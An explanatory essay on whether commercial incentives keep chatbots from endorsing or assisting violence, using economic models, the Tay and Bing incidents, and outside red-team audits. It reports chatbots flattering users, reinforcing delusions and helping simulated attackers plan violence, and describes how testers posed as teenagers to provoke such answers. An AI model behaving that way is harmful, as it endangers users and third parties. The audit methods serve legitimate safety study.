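# Do commercial incentives reliably prevent harmful chatbot outputs, and how can we measure it?

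## The claim and what would have to be measured

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI all run on large language models, programs that generate text piece by piece from patterns in an enormous body of writing. The companies that train these models, called developers, earn money from subscriptions, advertising, and fees that other companies, called deployers, pay to build their own products on the models.

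Chatbots occasionally produce harmful outputs, which are responses that encourage, endorse or help with serious harm to the user or someone else. Endorsement, which means approving of harm or urging it, is a separate fault from assistance, which means providing help with it. A chatbot can assist with harm even while expressing disapproval. The worst harmful outputs, such as praising a planned attack or encouraging a suicidal person to end their life, are extreme failures that almost everyone would condemn.

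The strongest form of the claim is that companies will prevent extreme failures, such as a chatbot endorsing violence, without being told to, because no company profits from them. Such output wins no customers, attracts news coverage, and may lead to a lawsuit.

A company can lose money from harmful chatbot outputs and still allow them, because prevention also costs money, and at some point another month of testing costs more than the company expects it to save. A company can also profit from a feature that makes harmful outputs more likely. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed Grok's "Unhinged" voice mode among the risks to its business in its 2026 share-sale filing, as PC Gamer reported, while still offering it.

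### How a chatbot gets its behaviour

The developer first trains the model on web pages, books and other writing, adjusting it until it predicts well what comes next. At this stage, the model can continue a hateful rant as fluently as a recipe. The developer can spend money on removing material before training. For instance, Anthropic screens out some scientific papers on dangerous viruses, according to *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025).

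The next stage is training on human ratings, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid workers write sample answers and rank answers generated by the model. The developer uses the rankings to build a second program that predicts which answer people would prefer, then adjusts the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted score. Some developers automate part of the grading by checking answers against written rules or principles. This stage produces much of a chatbot's refusal to endorse violence. It also produces some of its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the truth or their interests, because raters often like agreement.

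The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer or deployer places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. It might set the chatbot up as a patient tutor or a sarcastic friend. Changing it costs almost nothing, and a careless line can undo some of the effects of expensive training.

Filters are separate models, called classifiers, that scan users' messages and the finished chatbot's replies and block the ones they flag, usually with human moderators as backup. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of the safeguards in a developer's own app may be missing when another company connects to the model directly, and it reports little or no published research on how well such deployers make up for the missing safeguards.

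In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, urged companies to spend on pruning training data, feedback training, moderation, and keeping the model behind an interface that the developer can monitor. Belfield's example was GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months making safer before release. OpenAI's internal tests found it 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. So money and time do make a difference, but it is hard to tell how much from a relative figure, since a fall from 10% to 1.8% and a fall from 1% to 0.18% are both 82% reductions. Besides adding to wages, safety work delays release, and the training can make a chatbot refuse harmless requests, which annoys paying users.

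### What pushes a developer, and in which direction

The reputational incentive is the loss of users, customers, partners or staff that a developer expects when harmful outputs become known. It seems to work best when the buyers are businesses. Kahn reported that customers of the software company Salesforce, especially those in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Anthropic's model was more secure. Too much talk of danger may weaken the effect, though. Fortune (2026) suggested that the constant warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might be a problem for the company.

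Most individual users cannot test what they are buying. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to this situation. When buyers cannot tell careful products from careless ones with the same marketing, they discount everyone's claims equally, and the careful company gains little from its care. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), customers also see an industry's reputation more readily than the quality of one product, so a careless company can free-ride on its competitors' standards. Conversely, Anthropic said in its share-sale filing that a serious incident with anyone's advanced AI could harm its business, even if its own models played no part (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

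The financial incentive to prevent harmful outputs is their expected cost in damages, fines, insurance, financing and company value. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) links Grok's sexualised images to lawsuits, investigations and more than $500 million that SpaceX reserved for possible litigation losses.

The engagement incentive, which is the gain a developer expects from users who return more often or stay longer, works in the opposite direction. Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make products addictive. Amodei's company sells mainly to businesses, so he has an interest in saying this, but the mechanism does not depend on his motives. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that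 OpenAI had begun placing advertisements in ChatGPT by February 2026. The engagement incentive favours warmth, agreement and long conversations, which may become harmful when the user is suicidal or planning an attack. It hardly ever favours endorsing violence as such.

### The market alone, or the market plus the law

Much of the financial incentive exists only because of law. Developers pay damages to bereaved families only where courts will hold them liable, and pay fines only where there is a regulator. The claim that commercial incentives are enough can therefore mean either that customers, partners and staff would keep developers careful in a country with no relevant law, or that developers need no further rules given the liability they already face. Evidence for the second reading gives little support to the first. For example, a developer that adds safeguards a week after a lawsuit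 is responding to a cost created by a court or legislature.

The answers could well differ, because customers have little reason to punish harm that falls on strangers. The victim of an attack that a chatbot encouraged may never have used the chatbot. Economists call harm that falls on neither the maker nor the buyer an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the result as a typical market failure and adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In Anthropic's filing, for example, 93 of the 335 pages cover risk factors, by Ortutay's count, and these are by definition things that could hurt shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everybody else.

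The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw roughly the same line. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which summarises their essay, market incentives can line up with safety in aviation and self-driving cars because people can tell who caused an accident and the law settles who pays. Social media is their example of what happens without those conditions. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as calling safety "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions", so his optimism is about markets and regulation together.

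### The rival positions

Belfield makes the optimistic argument that a company cannot earn money from a model it has had to withdraw. He credited ChatGPT's success over Meta's rival models mainly to its safety, though he also mentioned its interface and word of mouth. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 made inappropriate and untrue statements as soon as it appeared in 2022, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. But Galactica's fault was that it invented academic papers, so it worked badly as a science model. Its withdrawal is good evidence that companies pull products that don't work, but weaker evidence about a product that works well for nearly everyone and occasionally does something terrible. Belfield also expected regulation to require safety work before long, so his argument didn't rely only on the market.

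Profit might also drive safety work if companies could sell safety tools. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post that accompanied the AI testing group Apollo Research's conversion into a company, argues that some tools both improve safety and make money. But these tools need buyers, and developers' reasons for buying them are in dispute.

On a more guarded view, Belfield is right about embarrassing outputs that become public. Developers will fix those because customers pay for a system that appears to do what they want. But customers cannot see whether the system behaves equally well in conversations nobody inspects, or whether it will continue to as models grow more capable, so they cannot easily reward either. Training on ratings may remove the faults that raters notice and leave others in place.

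Strauss and colleagues offer some support for this view. They sorted 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. Corporate work increasingly concentrated on models before release, and only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or use in medical and financial settings. The academic share was only 6%, so commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Published papers are also poor evidence of what companies do in private.

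The pessimists think the problem goes further. *Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, argues that whenever safety and growth conflict, "growth wins". Its evidence includes a 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot more flattering. "Whenever" is a strong word for a pattern drawn mostly from one company. The commentary also reports that OpenAI introduced a safer model after public scrutiny, as the optimists would predict, but then loosened it when users found it cold, which the optimists would not predict.

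These positions predict different results. The failure rate is the share of test conversations in which a chatbot gives a harmful output. If Belfield is right, it should be low at every developer with a product to protect. If the guarded view is right, it should be low on familiar tests and higher in long or unusual conversations. If the incentive to grow outweighs the incentive to prevent harm, safeguards should weaken wherever they make users spend less time with the chatbot or like it less.

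### Tay and Bing chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) describes extensive filtering, user studies and stress tests, and the company already ran a chatbot in China with some 40 million users. Within a day, a group of users had found a weakness and got Tay to post racist and inflammatory messages. Microsoft suspended the account after 16 hours, by Belfield's count, and after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. It apologised and said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. The speed of this response supports the claim about as well as any episode could, but Microsoft's attempts to prevent such messages failed despite its strong reasons to avoid them. The conditions were also unusually favourable to the claim, because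 Tay's messages were public and everyone knew the chatbot was Microsoft's. Withdrawing it also presumably cost little revenue, since Fortune (2016) had described Tay as a research project that might never become a product.

Microsoft added a chatbot built on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in a limited preview in February 2023. Reporters soon published bizarre exchanges. *Bing Unbound* collects several, including messages in which the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. Microsoft's post on the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reported that 71% of ratings on the AI-powered answers were positive. It conceded that sessions of 15 or more questions could go wrong, and said the company had not fully foreseen that people would use the chatbot for "social entertainment". Microsoft kept the chatbot running but capped conversations at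 five turns each and 50 turns a day, explaining in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. Users asked for longer chats back, and within days Microsoft promised them, remarking that its internal testing would not typically have turned up such sessions. The cap rose to six turns and then, as Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported in March, to ten, with 120 a day. By then Bing had reached 100 million daily users. Optimists can point to a quick repair that Microsoft relaxed with care, while pessimists can reply that the repair was the cheapest available, that Microsoft began to loosen it as soon as users complained, and that the scandal did no obvious damage to Bing's popularity. We can't tell from this case who is right, because nobody knows how many users Bing would have had without the scandal.

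### What "reliably" would have to mean

Nobody expects a failure rate of zero. A usable definition has to say how rare extreme failures must be, at which developers, for how long and under what competitive pressure. Let $q_{d,t}$ be the prevalence of extreme failures for developer $d$ at time $t$, that is, the share of real conversations that contain one. Prevention is reliable if

$$q_{d,t} \le q^{*} \quad \text{for every developer } d \text{ and every time } t,$$

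where $q^{*}$ is the highest prevalence that society will tolerate and the times include the ones when competition is fiercest.

The threshold for extreme failures has to be very low because the number of conversations is so large. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Kahn. If each user had one conversation a week, a chatbot that avoided extreme failures in 99.99% of conversations would still produce 80,000 failures a week. At a rate of one in a million, it would produce 800.

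The condition covers every developer because an average would hide the worst one, and a user who wants approval can go to whichever chatbot gives it. Fortune (2023) reported an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that other companies would not apply some of OpenAI's safety limits. If he was right, the incentives that influenced OpenAI were not having the same effect on every developer.

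Harmful outputs would have to be measured over time, because developers replace their models every few months and public attention fades. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. It also notes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival. Anthropic markets itself on safety and is still under this pressure. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in February 2026 of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company". A good record from a period of weak competition is therefore little evidence of how a developer will behave when a competitor is about to overtake it.

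A high prevalence of harmful outputs at developers with a great deal to lose would be strong evidence against the claim, but a low prevalence would leave it open, since staff conscience or fear of new laws could produce the same result. Crediting commercial incentives requires tracing how the financial cost of harmful outputs affects what developers do.

### The chain from harm to changed conduct

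For commercial incentives to work, five things have to happen in order: harm occurs, people outside the company notice it, they trace it to the developer, it costs the developer money, and the developer changes what it does in response. A company may act before any harm occurs, but only because it expects the rest of the sequence to follow. The rates at each step multiply, so if outsiders notice one harmful output in ten, trace half of those to the developer, and a third of the traced cases cost it money, then the developer pays for one harmful output in sixty.

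Failure rates and prevalence measure whether harm occurs and how often. Harm is less certain to be noticed than the Tay case suggests, because most conversations with chatbots are private. As Strauss and colleagues stress, developers hold the logs and incident reports, and outside researchers mostly cannot see them. Some victims do not notice the harm either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions the growing number of cases in which a chatbot slowly reinforces a user's delusions.

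Harm is harder to trace to the developer when the chatbot carries a deployer's brand, when the harm comes months after the conversation, or when the user was already in danger before the conversation. Even when everyone can trace the harm, it may cost the developer little if its customers don't mind and no court awards damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) also finds, through economic modeling, that the company supplying the AI model may spend too little on safety because it does not collect the full benefit.

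A company that loses money over a harmful output can retrain its model, but it can also patch only the exchange that made the news, or hire better lawyers. Strauss and colleagues, looking at emerging lawsuits over AI products, describe companies responding to real harms with minimal and sometimes counterproductive changes. An announcement of new safeguards is therefore weak evidence that the loss led the company to make its model safer. Better evidence would be a drop in the model's failure rate after the loss that was larger than any drop at developers that had no such loss.

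## When profit alone would lead a developer to prevent harm

A developer that pays for only one harmful output in sixty still has a financial reason to prevent some harmful outputs. How many it prevents depends on what prevention costs. Each additional million dollars of safety work prevents fewer harmful outputs than the last, and a company that cares only about profit stops spending when the next million would save it less than a million.

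### A worked example

Suppose that a developer spends *s* million dollars a year on safety, and that this leaves

$$N(s) = 1000\,e^{-s/50}$$

harmful events a year, each costing society $5 million. The numbers are only illustrative. With no spending there are 1,000 events, and every extra $35 million or so halves the number that remain.

Society loses both the money spent on safety and the remaining harm, which together come to

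$$s + 5N(s) = s + 5000\,e^{-s/50}.$$

This total is lowest where its slope is zero. Economists call that requirement the first-order condition, and here it gives

$$1 - 100\,e^{-s/50} = 0, \qquad s = 50\ln 100 \approx 230.$$

Ten events remain. By then it costs $5 million to prevent one more, which is exactly the damage the event would do.

Now let the developer bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and so on. Its own costs are the safety budget plus $500,000 per event, so its first-order condition is

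$$1 - 10\,e^{-s/50} = 0, \qquad s = 50\ln 10 \approx 115.$$

The developer stops spending at half the budget that would be best for society, and 100 events remain. Spending another $1 million would prevent about two of them and spare society almost $10 million, but it would save the developer slightly less than $1 million.

Finally, suppose that safety work makes the chatbot less popular, so that each $1 million of it also loses the developer $1 million in usage. Safety now costs the developer twice as much, and the condition becomes

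$$2 - 10\,e^{-s/50} = 0, \qquad s = 50\ln 5 \approx 80,$$

which leaves 200 events. All three results follow from one formula. If the developer bears a share θ of the harm and loses *u* dollars of usage for every dollar of safety, it stops when

$$N = \frac{10\,(1+u)}{\theta}$$

events remain, or spends nothing at all if that number is above 1,000. Halving the developer's share of the harm therefore doubles the number of events. The last two rows below apply the formula to a developer that pays for one event in sixty.

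| What the decision-maker pays for | Safety spending ($m) | Events left | Harm to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | 230 | 10 | 50 |
| A tenth of the harm | 115 | 100 | 500 |
| A tenth of the harm, plus lost usage | 80 | 200 | 1,000 |
| A sixtieth of the harm | 26 | 600 | 3,000 |
| A sixtieth of the harm, plus lost usage | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Safety can also win customers, in which case *u* is negative. But a developer that bears a tenth of the harm and cares only about profit would cut the number of events to ten only if every $1 million it spent on safety brought in $900,000 of extra profit.

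Nobody outside the companies knows the real curve, and the companies may not either. The example also assumes that every event does the same damage, which rules out a rare disaster that could bankrupt the developer. It keeps the number of users fixed, although a developer that doubles its users at the same failure rate roughly doubles the harm. It includes no competitors, who could make a delayed release expensive. It treats safety as a single sum of money, while a real developer chooses what to fix and could spend the whole budget on the faults that journalists are likely to find. Finally, if the events are deaths, many people will reject the idea that ten of them are acceptable because preventing them would cost too much. Accepting that objection would put the best budget above $230 million and make the developer's shortfall larger.

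### Harm to users and harm to strangers

The share θ could be small for two reasons, which *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) distinguishes. Companies under-invest in safety when buyers cannot find out how safe a product is, and also when the harm falls on people who never bought it. The first reason applies when a chatbot encourages a user to self-harm. Users would presumably avoid such a chatbot if they knew about the risk, so publishing reliable failure rates would help. If a chatbot endorses violence and a user attacks a stranger, the second reason applies. Even perfectly informed users could keep paying for that chatbot, and some might prefer it. Publishing failure rates does much less to prevent this kind of harm, unless courts, regulators or more scrupulous customers act on them.

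The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this externality with sexual images generated without the subject's consent, which harm victims psychologically and socially. Liability could in principle make the company pay for this harm, but the report expresses doubt that existing law does so reliably, because harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, outsiders cannot see how the company managed the risk, and responsibility is spread over the developer, the application builder, the deployer and the user. The report adds that governments face the same temptation as companies, since a country that slows its developers may fall behind one that doesn't.

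This argument gives good reason to think that developers spend too little on preventing harm, but it doesn't estimate how much too little. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking and reasoned from other industries. Competing firms tend to under-invest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and products gain value as more people use them. Its example was early commercial aviation, where some airlines on thin margins cut corners to keep fares down. They did so even though a plane crash is public and kills the airline's own customers, so in that respect the comparison understates the problem for chatbots. But it may overstate the problem in another respect, because a company that expects large profits for years has more to lose than those airlines did.

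### When reputation is enough

The standard economic account of reputation deals with how much more a company must have to lose. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when companies would keep their promises about quality if no court could enforce them. They assumed that managers place no value on honesty and that buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Their other assumptions all favour the buyers, who know which company made which product and talk to each other at no cost. If a company cheats one buyer, all of them know by the next purchase and never trust it again.

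Even this is not enough. In a perfectly competitive market the price only just covers costs, so an honest company earns nothing extra in future and loses nothing by cheating today. Buyers have to pay a premium that makes honesty worth continuing. If honest sales bring a profit of $H$ in each purchase period, cheating brings a single profit of $C$, and the interest rate over one period is $r$, the company stays honest when

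$$\frac{H}{r} > \frac{C}{1+r}.$$

At an interest rate of 5%, cheating is more profitable than honesty only if it brings in more than 21 periods' worth of honest profit. A chatbot developer would be cheating if it advertised a safe product while skimping on the work that makes it safe.

Chatbot developers depend on repeat customers. Subscribers pay every month and many people use a chatbot every day, so a developer whose users would all leave after one bad month has little time to profit from skimping on safety. This incentive disappears if the company has no future business to lose. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers know in advance which period will be a company's last, no price premium can keep it honest in that period. Buyers then expect it to cheat at the end, which removes its reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the first. A start-up about to run out of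 money is in nearly this position. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that even highly valued AI start-ups face pressure to survive as well as to win the race for market dominance, and that together these pressures push their care against rare disasters further below the efficient level.

The condition that buyers find out about bad quality holds much less well for chatbots. Someone who has one conversation a week for fifty years has 2,600 conversations. If one conversation in a million contains an extreme failure, this person's chance of encountering one is about 0.3%, and at one in a hundred thousand it is still under 3%. An ordinary user would therefore hardly notice a tenfold difference in safety and has to learn about it from others. But conversations are private, and people who receive a harmful output may not report it because they have died, are ashamed, or are pleased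 with it, as someone planning an attack might be with encouragement.

Let $g$ be what the developer saves by skimping once, $V$ the present value of its future profits, and $\pi$ the chance that buyers find out and leave. The developer behaves well if

$$\pi V > g.$$

Klein and Leffler's main model assumes that every case of cheating becomes known ($\pi = 1$). If only one case in a hundred becomes known, the future profits needed to deter cheating are a hundred times as large. They note in a footnote that imperfect communication raises the premium, but that a large company has less to gain from cheating because a buyer's friends and family have probably bought from it too. That should make ChatGPT easier to discipline than a companion app with a few thousand users.

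Buyers also need to know whom to blame, or a careless company can free-ride on its industry's reputation. Independent retailers can also spoil a product whose brand they don't own. Klein and Leffler mention the brewer Coors, whose unpasteurised beer had to stay cold on the way to the customer. Coors appears to have given wholesalers exclusive territories and controlled retail prices so that its distributors earned enough to justify refrigerating the beer. Deployers can similarly spoil a model with a careless system prompt, but the developer has a comparable interest in policing them only if the public would connect the result with the developer.

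Future profits give a company a reason to prevent harm only to the extent that it would lose them along with its reputation. Money already spent on a brand works like a deposit that the company forfeits if buyers leave. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer that nobody trusts will struggle to recover that, although it can still rent out its data centres. Companies with many products may have the most to lose if customers disgusted by a chatbot would also drop the company's other products. A price war weakens the incentive to prevent harm because it reduces the profits a company would lose by damaging its reputation.

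Klein and Leffler's account also assumes that bad quality hurts the person who paid for it, so the incentive it describes gives little protection to a stranger whom a user attacks. This fits the economist Jonathan Karpoff's finding that markets punish companies far more for cheating customers than for harming outsiders. A developer's concern for its reputation should therefore work well to stop a chatbot from insulting the public under the developer's name, as Tay did, but badly to stop one from privately agreeing with a dangerous user.

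### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they do

Courts can make developers pay for harms that customers ignore. They could even correct for harms that nobody notices. If one victim in ten sues successfully, awarding ten times the damage makes the developer's expected payment equal the full harm. Damages only work as an incentive, however, if the developer can pay them.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what happens when it can't. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, since it loses everything in either case. To see the effect on safety, replace the thousand events of the earlier example with a single possible disaster that would cost $5 billion and has a probability of exp(−*s*/50). The best budget for society is again $230 million, which leaves a 1% chance of disaster. A company with $500 million in assets minimises

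$$s + 500\,e^{-s/50},$$

so it spends $115 million and leaves a 10% chance. With less than $50 million in assets, the company spends nothing. Shavell proved that this pattern is general when companies must pay for all the harm they cause: those with very few assets take no care, and above that point care rises with assets. Such companies also take up dangerous activities too readily. His example is an electricity company that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage because it has only a hundred million to lose.

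The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law requires spending the full $230 million on care, the company with $500 million in assets can comply and owe nothing, or spend $115 million and pay another $50 million in damages on average. Negligence is cheaper, at $165 million in total, so the company doesn't comply. Once its assets pass about $1.84 billion, complying is cheaper, even though the company still could not pay for the whole disaster. The rule only works if a court can say what proper care is, and that standard is still unsettled for chatbots.

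Shavell's problem barely applies to the largest developers when the harm is a single death. SpaceX could reserve more than $500 million for possible litigation losses. The problem matters for small deployers, some of which sell companion apps to vulnerable people, and for disasters so large that no developer could pay for them.

Insurance is one remedy, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the party with $30,000 insured itself against the full $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would cover losses it would never have paid. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore favours requiring companies that build the most advanced AI to insure against catastrophic risks, and expects insurers to insist on minimum safety measures. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to help when insurers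 can observe how careful their clients are and to weaken care when they can't. In the 1986 model, a fully insured company takes no precautions if its insurer can't observe them. Shavell thought insurers could check an installed safety device more easily than the quality of staff training. Similarly, an insurer could confirm that a chatbot has a filter for messages about suicide, but would find it harder to judge whether the developer had tested long conversations properly.

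### When one company trains the model and others sell the chatbot

The cases so far assume that the same company pays for safety and suffers from failure. Often, though, a developer supplies the AI model and deployers deal with the customers. Tsoy models one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose customer-service chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the main version, only the deployers suffer when that happens, through lost reputation or fines.

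The developer first decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains separately with each deployer over the fee for using the model. Next, the deployers decide how much safety training of their own to add, and finally how much to sell, knowing that larger total sales push prices down. Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later steps.

Safety becomes cheaper to provide as training data accumulates. A deployer's cost per unit sold, before the fee, is

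$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $n$ is the amount of safety data the developer trains on and $k$ is the amount the deployer adds. The constant $a$ covers costs that no amount of training removes, $b$ reflects how much accidents cost the deployer, and $\beta$ sets how quickly accidents become rarer as data is added. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the developer's data because it is less relevant to any one deployer's business. Tsoy takes the form of this formula from scaling laws, which are observed patterns in how a model's errors fall as its training data grows.

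Working backwards, each deployer adds data until the last piece saves as much as it costs:

$$\frac{\beta A b}{(k+n^{\rho})^{\beta+1}} = \lambda, \qquad k + n^{\rho} = \left(\frac{\beta A b}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The price of a piece of data is $\lambda$, and $A$ measures how much profit the deployer loses when its unit cost rises. The deployer aims for a fixed combined total, so if the developer does more, the deployer does correspondingly less. The finished product gets no safer until the developer's contribution alone exceeds that total.

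Competition makes $A$ larger for one deployer than for all of them together. A deployer with a safer chatbot has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from its competitors. It counts those customers as a gain, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from the switch. For $m$ deployers whose products are similar to a degree $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, Tsoy's formulas make the deployer's $A$ larger than the industry's by a factor of

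$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}.$$

With five deployers, $\gamma$ at one half and $\beta$ at 1, the factor is 2.33, and the deployers aim for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profit. This amount is too much only from the shareholders' point of view. It is about 3% less than would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which is the industry's profit plus consumers' benefits from the product, not counting the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In the model, more competition does not always increase safety, because it also reduces the profits that safety protects.

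The developer pays for all of its own safety training but collects only part of the benefit. Its training saves every deployer money, and bargaining gives it a share of those savings. Suppose the developer gets half of the savings and charges a flat subscription, $\rho$ is one half, and the deployers still do some training themselves. The developer then trains on a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more, but each negotiates alone. The shortfall isn't inevitable, since the developer's return grows with the number of deployers. If there are enough of them, it may do so much training that they add none.

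Making the developer legally liable does not always improve safety. In an extension, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer has no effect on safety, because the developer charges higher fees to compensate. Adding new liability raises safety investment if training can prevent most accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost reduces everyone's profits, and safety investment can fall.

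Tsoy's model covers frequent, lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, so it cannot show whether a developer would guard against a disaster it could never pay for. It assumes that deployers are all alike and that access to the AI model never lets one of them drive the others out of business. The results on regulation also assume perfect enforcement. Tsoy's model fits a travel agency's help desk better than ChatGPT or Grok, whose developers deal with the public directly and take the blame under their own names.

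### How a weak safety rule can make products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for the finished product never reduces safety. A standard below what deployers already do has no effect, and a higher one raises safety, though a very strict one may stop deployers from using the AI model at all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reached a different result with a simpler model. In it, a developer brings a product up to some level of safety, a deployer can then raise it further, and the two split revenue that grows with the final level. Each one's cost grows with the square of the improvement it makes.

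In the simplest case that Laufer and colleagues consider, every cost and revenue constant equals 1 and the two companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25, the deployer raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator then requires only the deployer to reach 0.49, just below the existing level, the developer can do nothing and leave the deployer to meet the standard alone. The deployer complies because it still earns slightly more than it would by giving up. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's drops to about 0.005. Laufer and colleagues proved that in every game of this form where the two companies share the revenue, some weak standard has this effect.

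In their model, the remedy is to regulate both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than it did without rules. The companies could not achieve this by agreement, because the deployer moves last and would profit by doing less than it promised. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

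Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The order of events seems to matter too. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the companies fix the revenue split before either invests, so a developer that does less keeps its full share. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, so a developer that has done little has less to sell. Whether a weak rule for deployers would backfire may therefore depend on their contracts with developers.

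In both models, a safer product is more profitable, other things being equal. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises with safety, while Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the deployer money and that safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. Neither set of assumptions holds for a companion app whose users stay longer when it agrees with everything they say.

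## Testing chatbots from outside for support of violence

Outsiders can't see how much a developer spends on safety, but they can pose as users, send its chatbot messages about violence and count the bad responses. Two such tests published in 2026 got very different results for the same product. In *Killer Apps*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN found that Meta AI helped would-be attackers in 97% of responses. About six months after CCDH and CNN ran their tests, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tried more persistently to get harmful content from Meta AI and succeeded in only 5% of attempts. Meta may have improved the chatbot in between. But the two teams also made different choices at almost every step, any of which can change the result.

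### Deciding what counts as a failure

Testers first have to decide whether they are looking for chatbots that endorse violence, assist with it, or fail to discourage it. A chatbot can assist and discourage in the same response, for example by supplying a map of a school along with a warning, or do neither by changing the subject. Endorsement seems to be by far the rarest of the three faults, so a test that counts only endorsement will make chatbots look safest.

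*Killer Apps* mainly measured assistance. According to Voronoi's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Help Troubled Users Plan Violence*, a response "assisted" if it gave actionable information that could support the user's violent intent. Otherwise, the graders marked it as a refusal or as not actionable. They judged discouragement separately. Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* defines discouragement as recognising the violent intent and warning the user about safety, morality or the law.

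Some of the information that counted as assistance is easy to find elsewhere. Kaun (2026), presenting the results for the CCDH, listed maps of schools and political offices, and advice on where to buy weapons. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, uses the stricter standard of "uplift", which is what the chatbot adds to what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time. The testers measured uplift by automatically running equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the chatbot's response. Uplift is the better measure of how much danger a chatbot adds. The CCDH's looser standard may be more useful for studying reputational incentives, though, because a newspaper will report that a chatbot gave a school's layout to an angry 13-year-old even if the layout was already online.

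*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) came closer to measuring endorsement. The researchers posed as users drawn to antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, talked to ten chatbots, and scored 1,800 responses from 1 (rejecting the harmful premise) to 5 (endorsing or facilitating harm). About one response in thirty from the nine mainstream chatbots was high-risk, meaning it clearly validated harmful beliefs or hostility. The high-risk responses more often confirmed a conspiracy theory than called for violence, so these chatbots presumably endorsed violence in well under one response in thirty.

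### Choosing who asks

*Killer Apps* used 18 scenarios, nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland, according to MEXC's *Popular chatbots become ‘willing accomplices’ in violent attacks* (2026). The scenarios included school shootings, bombings of religious sites and assassinations. The testers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked about places to target and weapons to use, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They also planted clues, such as racist remarks and slang from misogynist "incel" forums, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Obvious clues make a failure harder to excuse, but they also make the test easier for a chatbot trained to look for them, so a chatbot that scores well may still help users who hide their motives.

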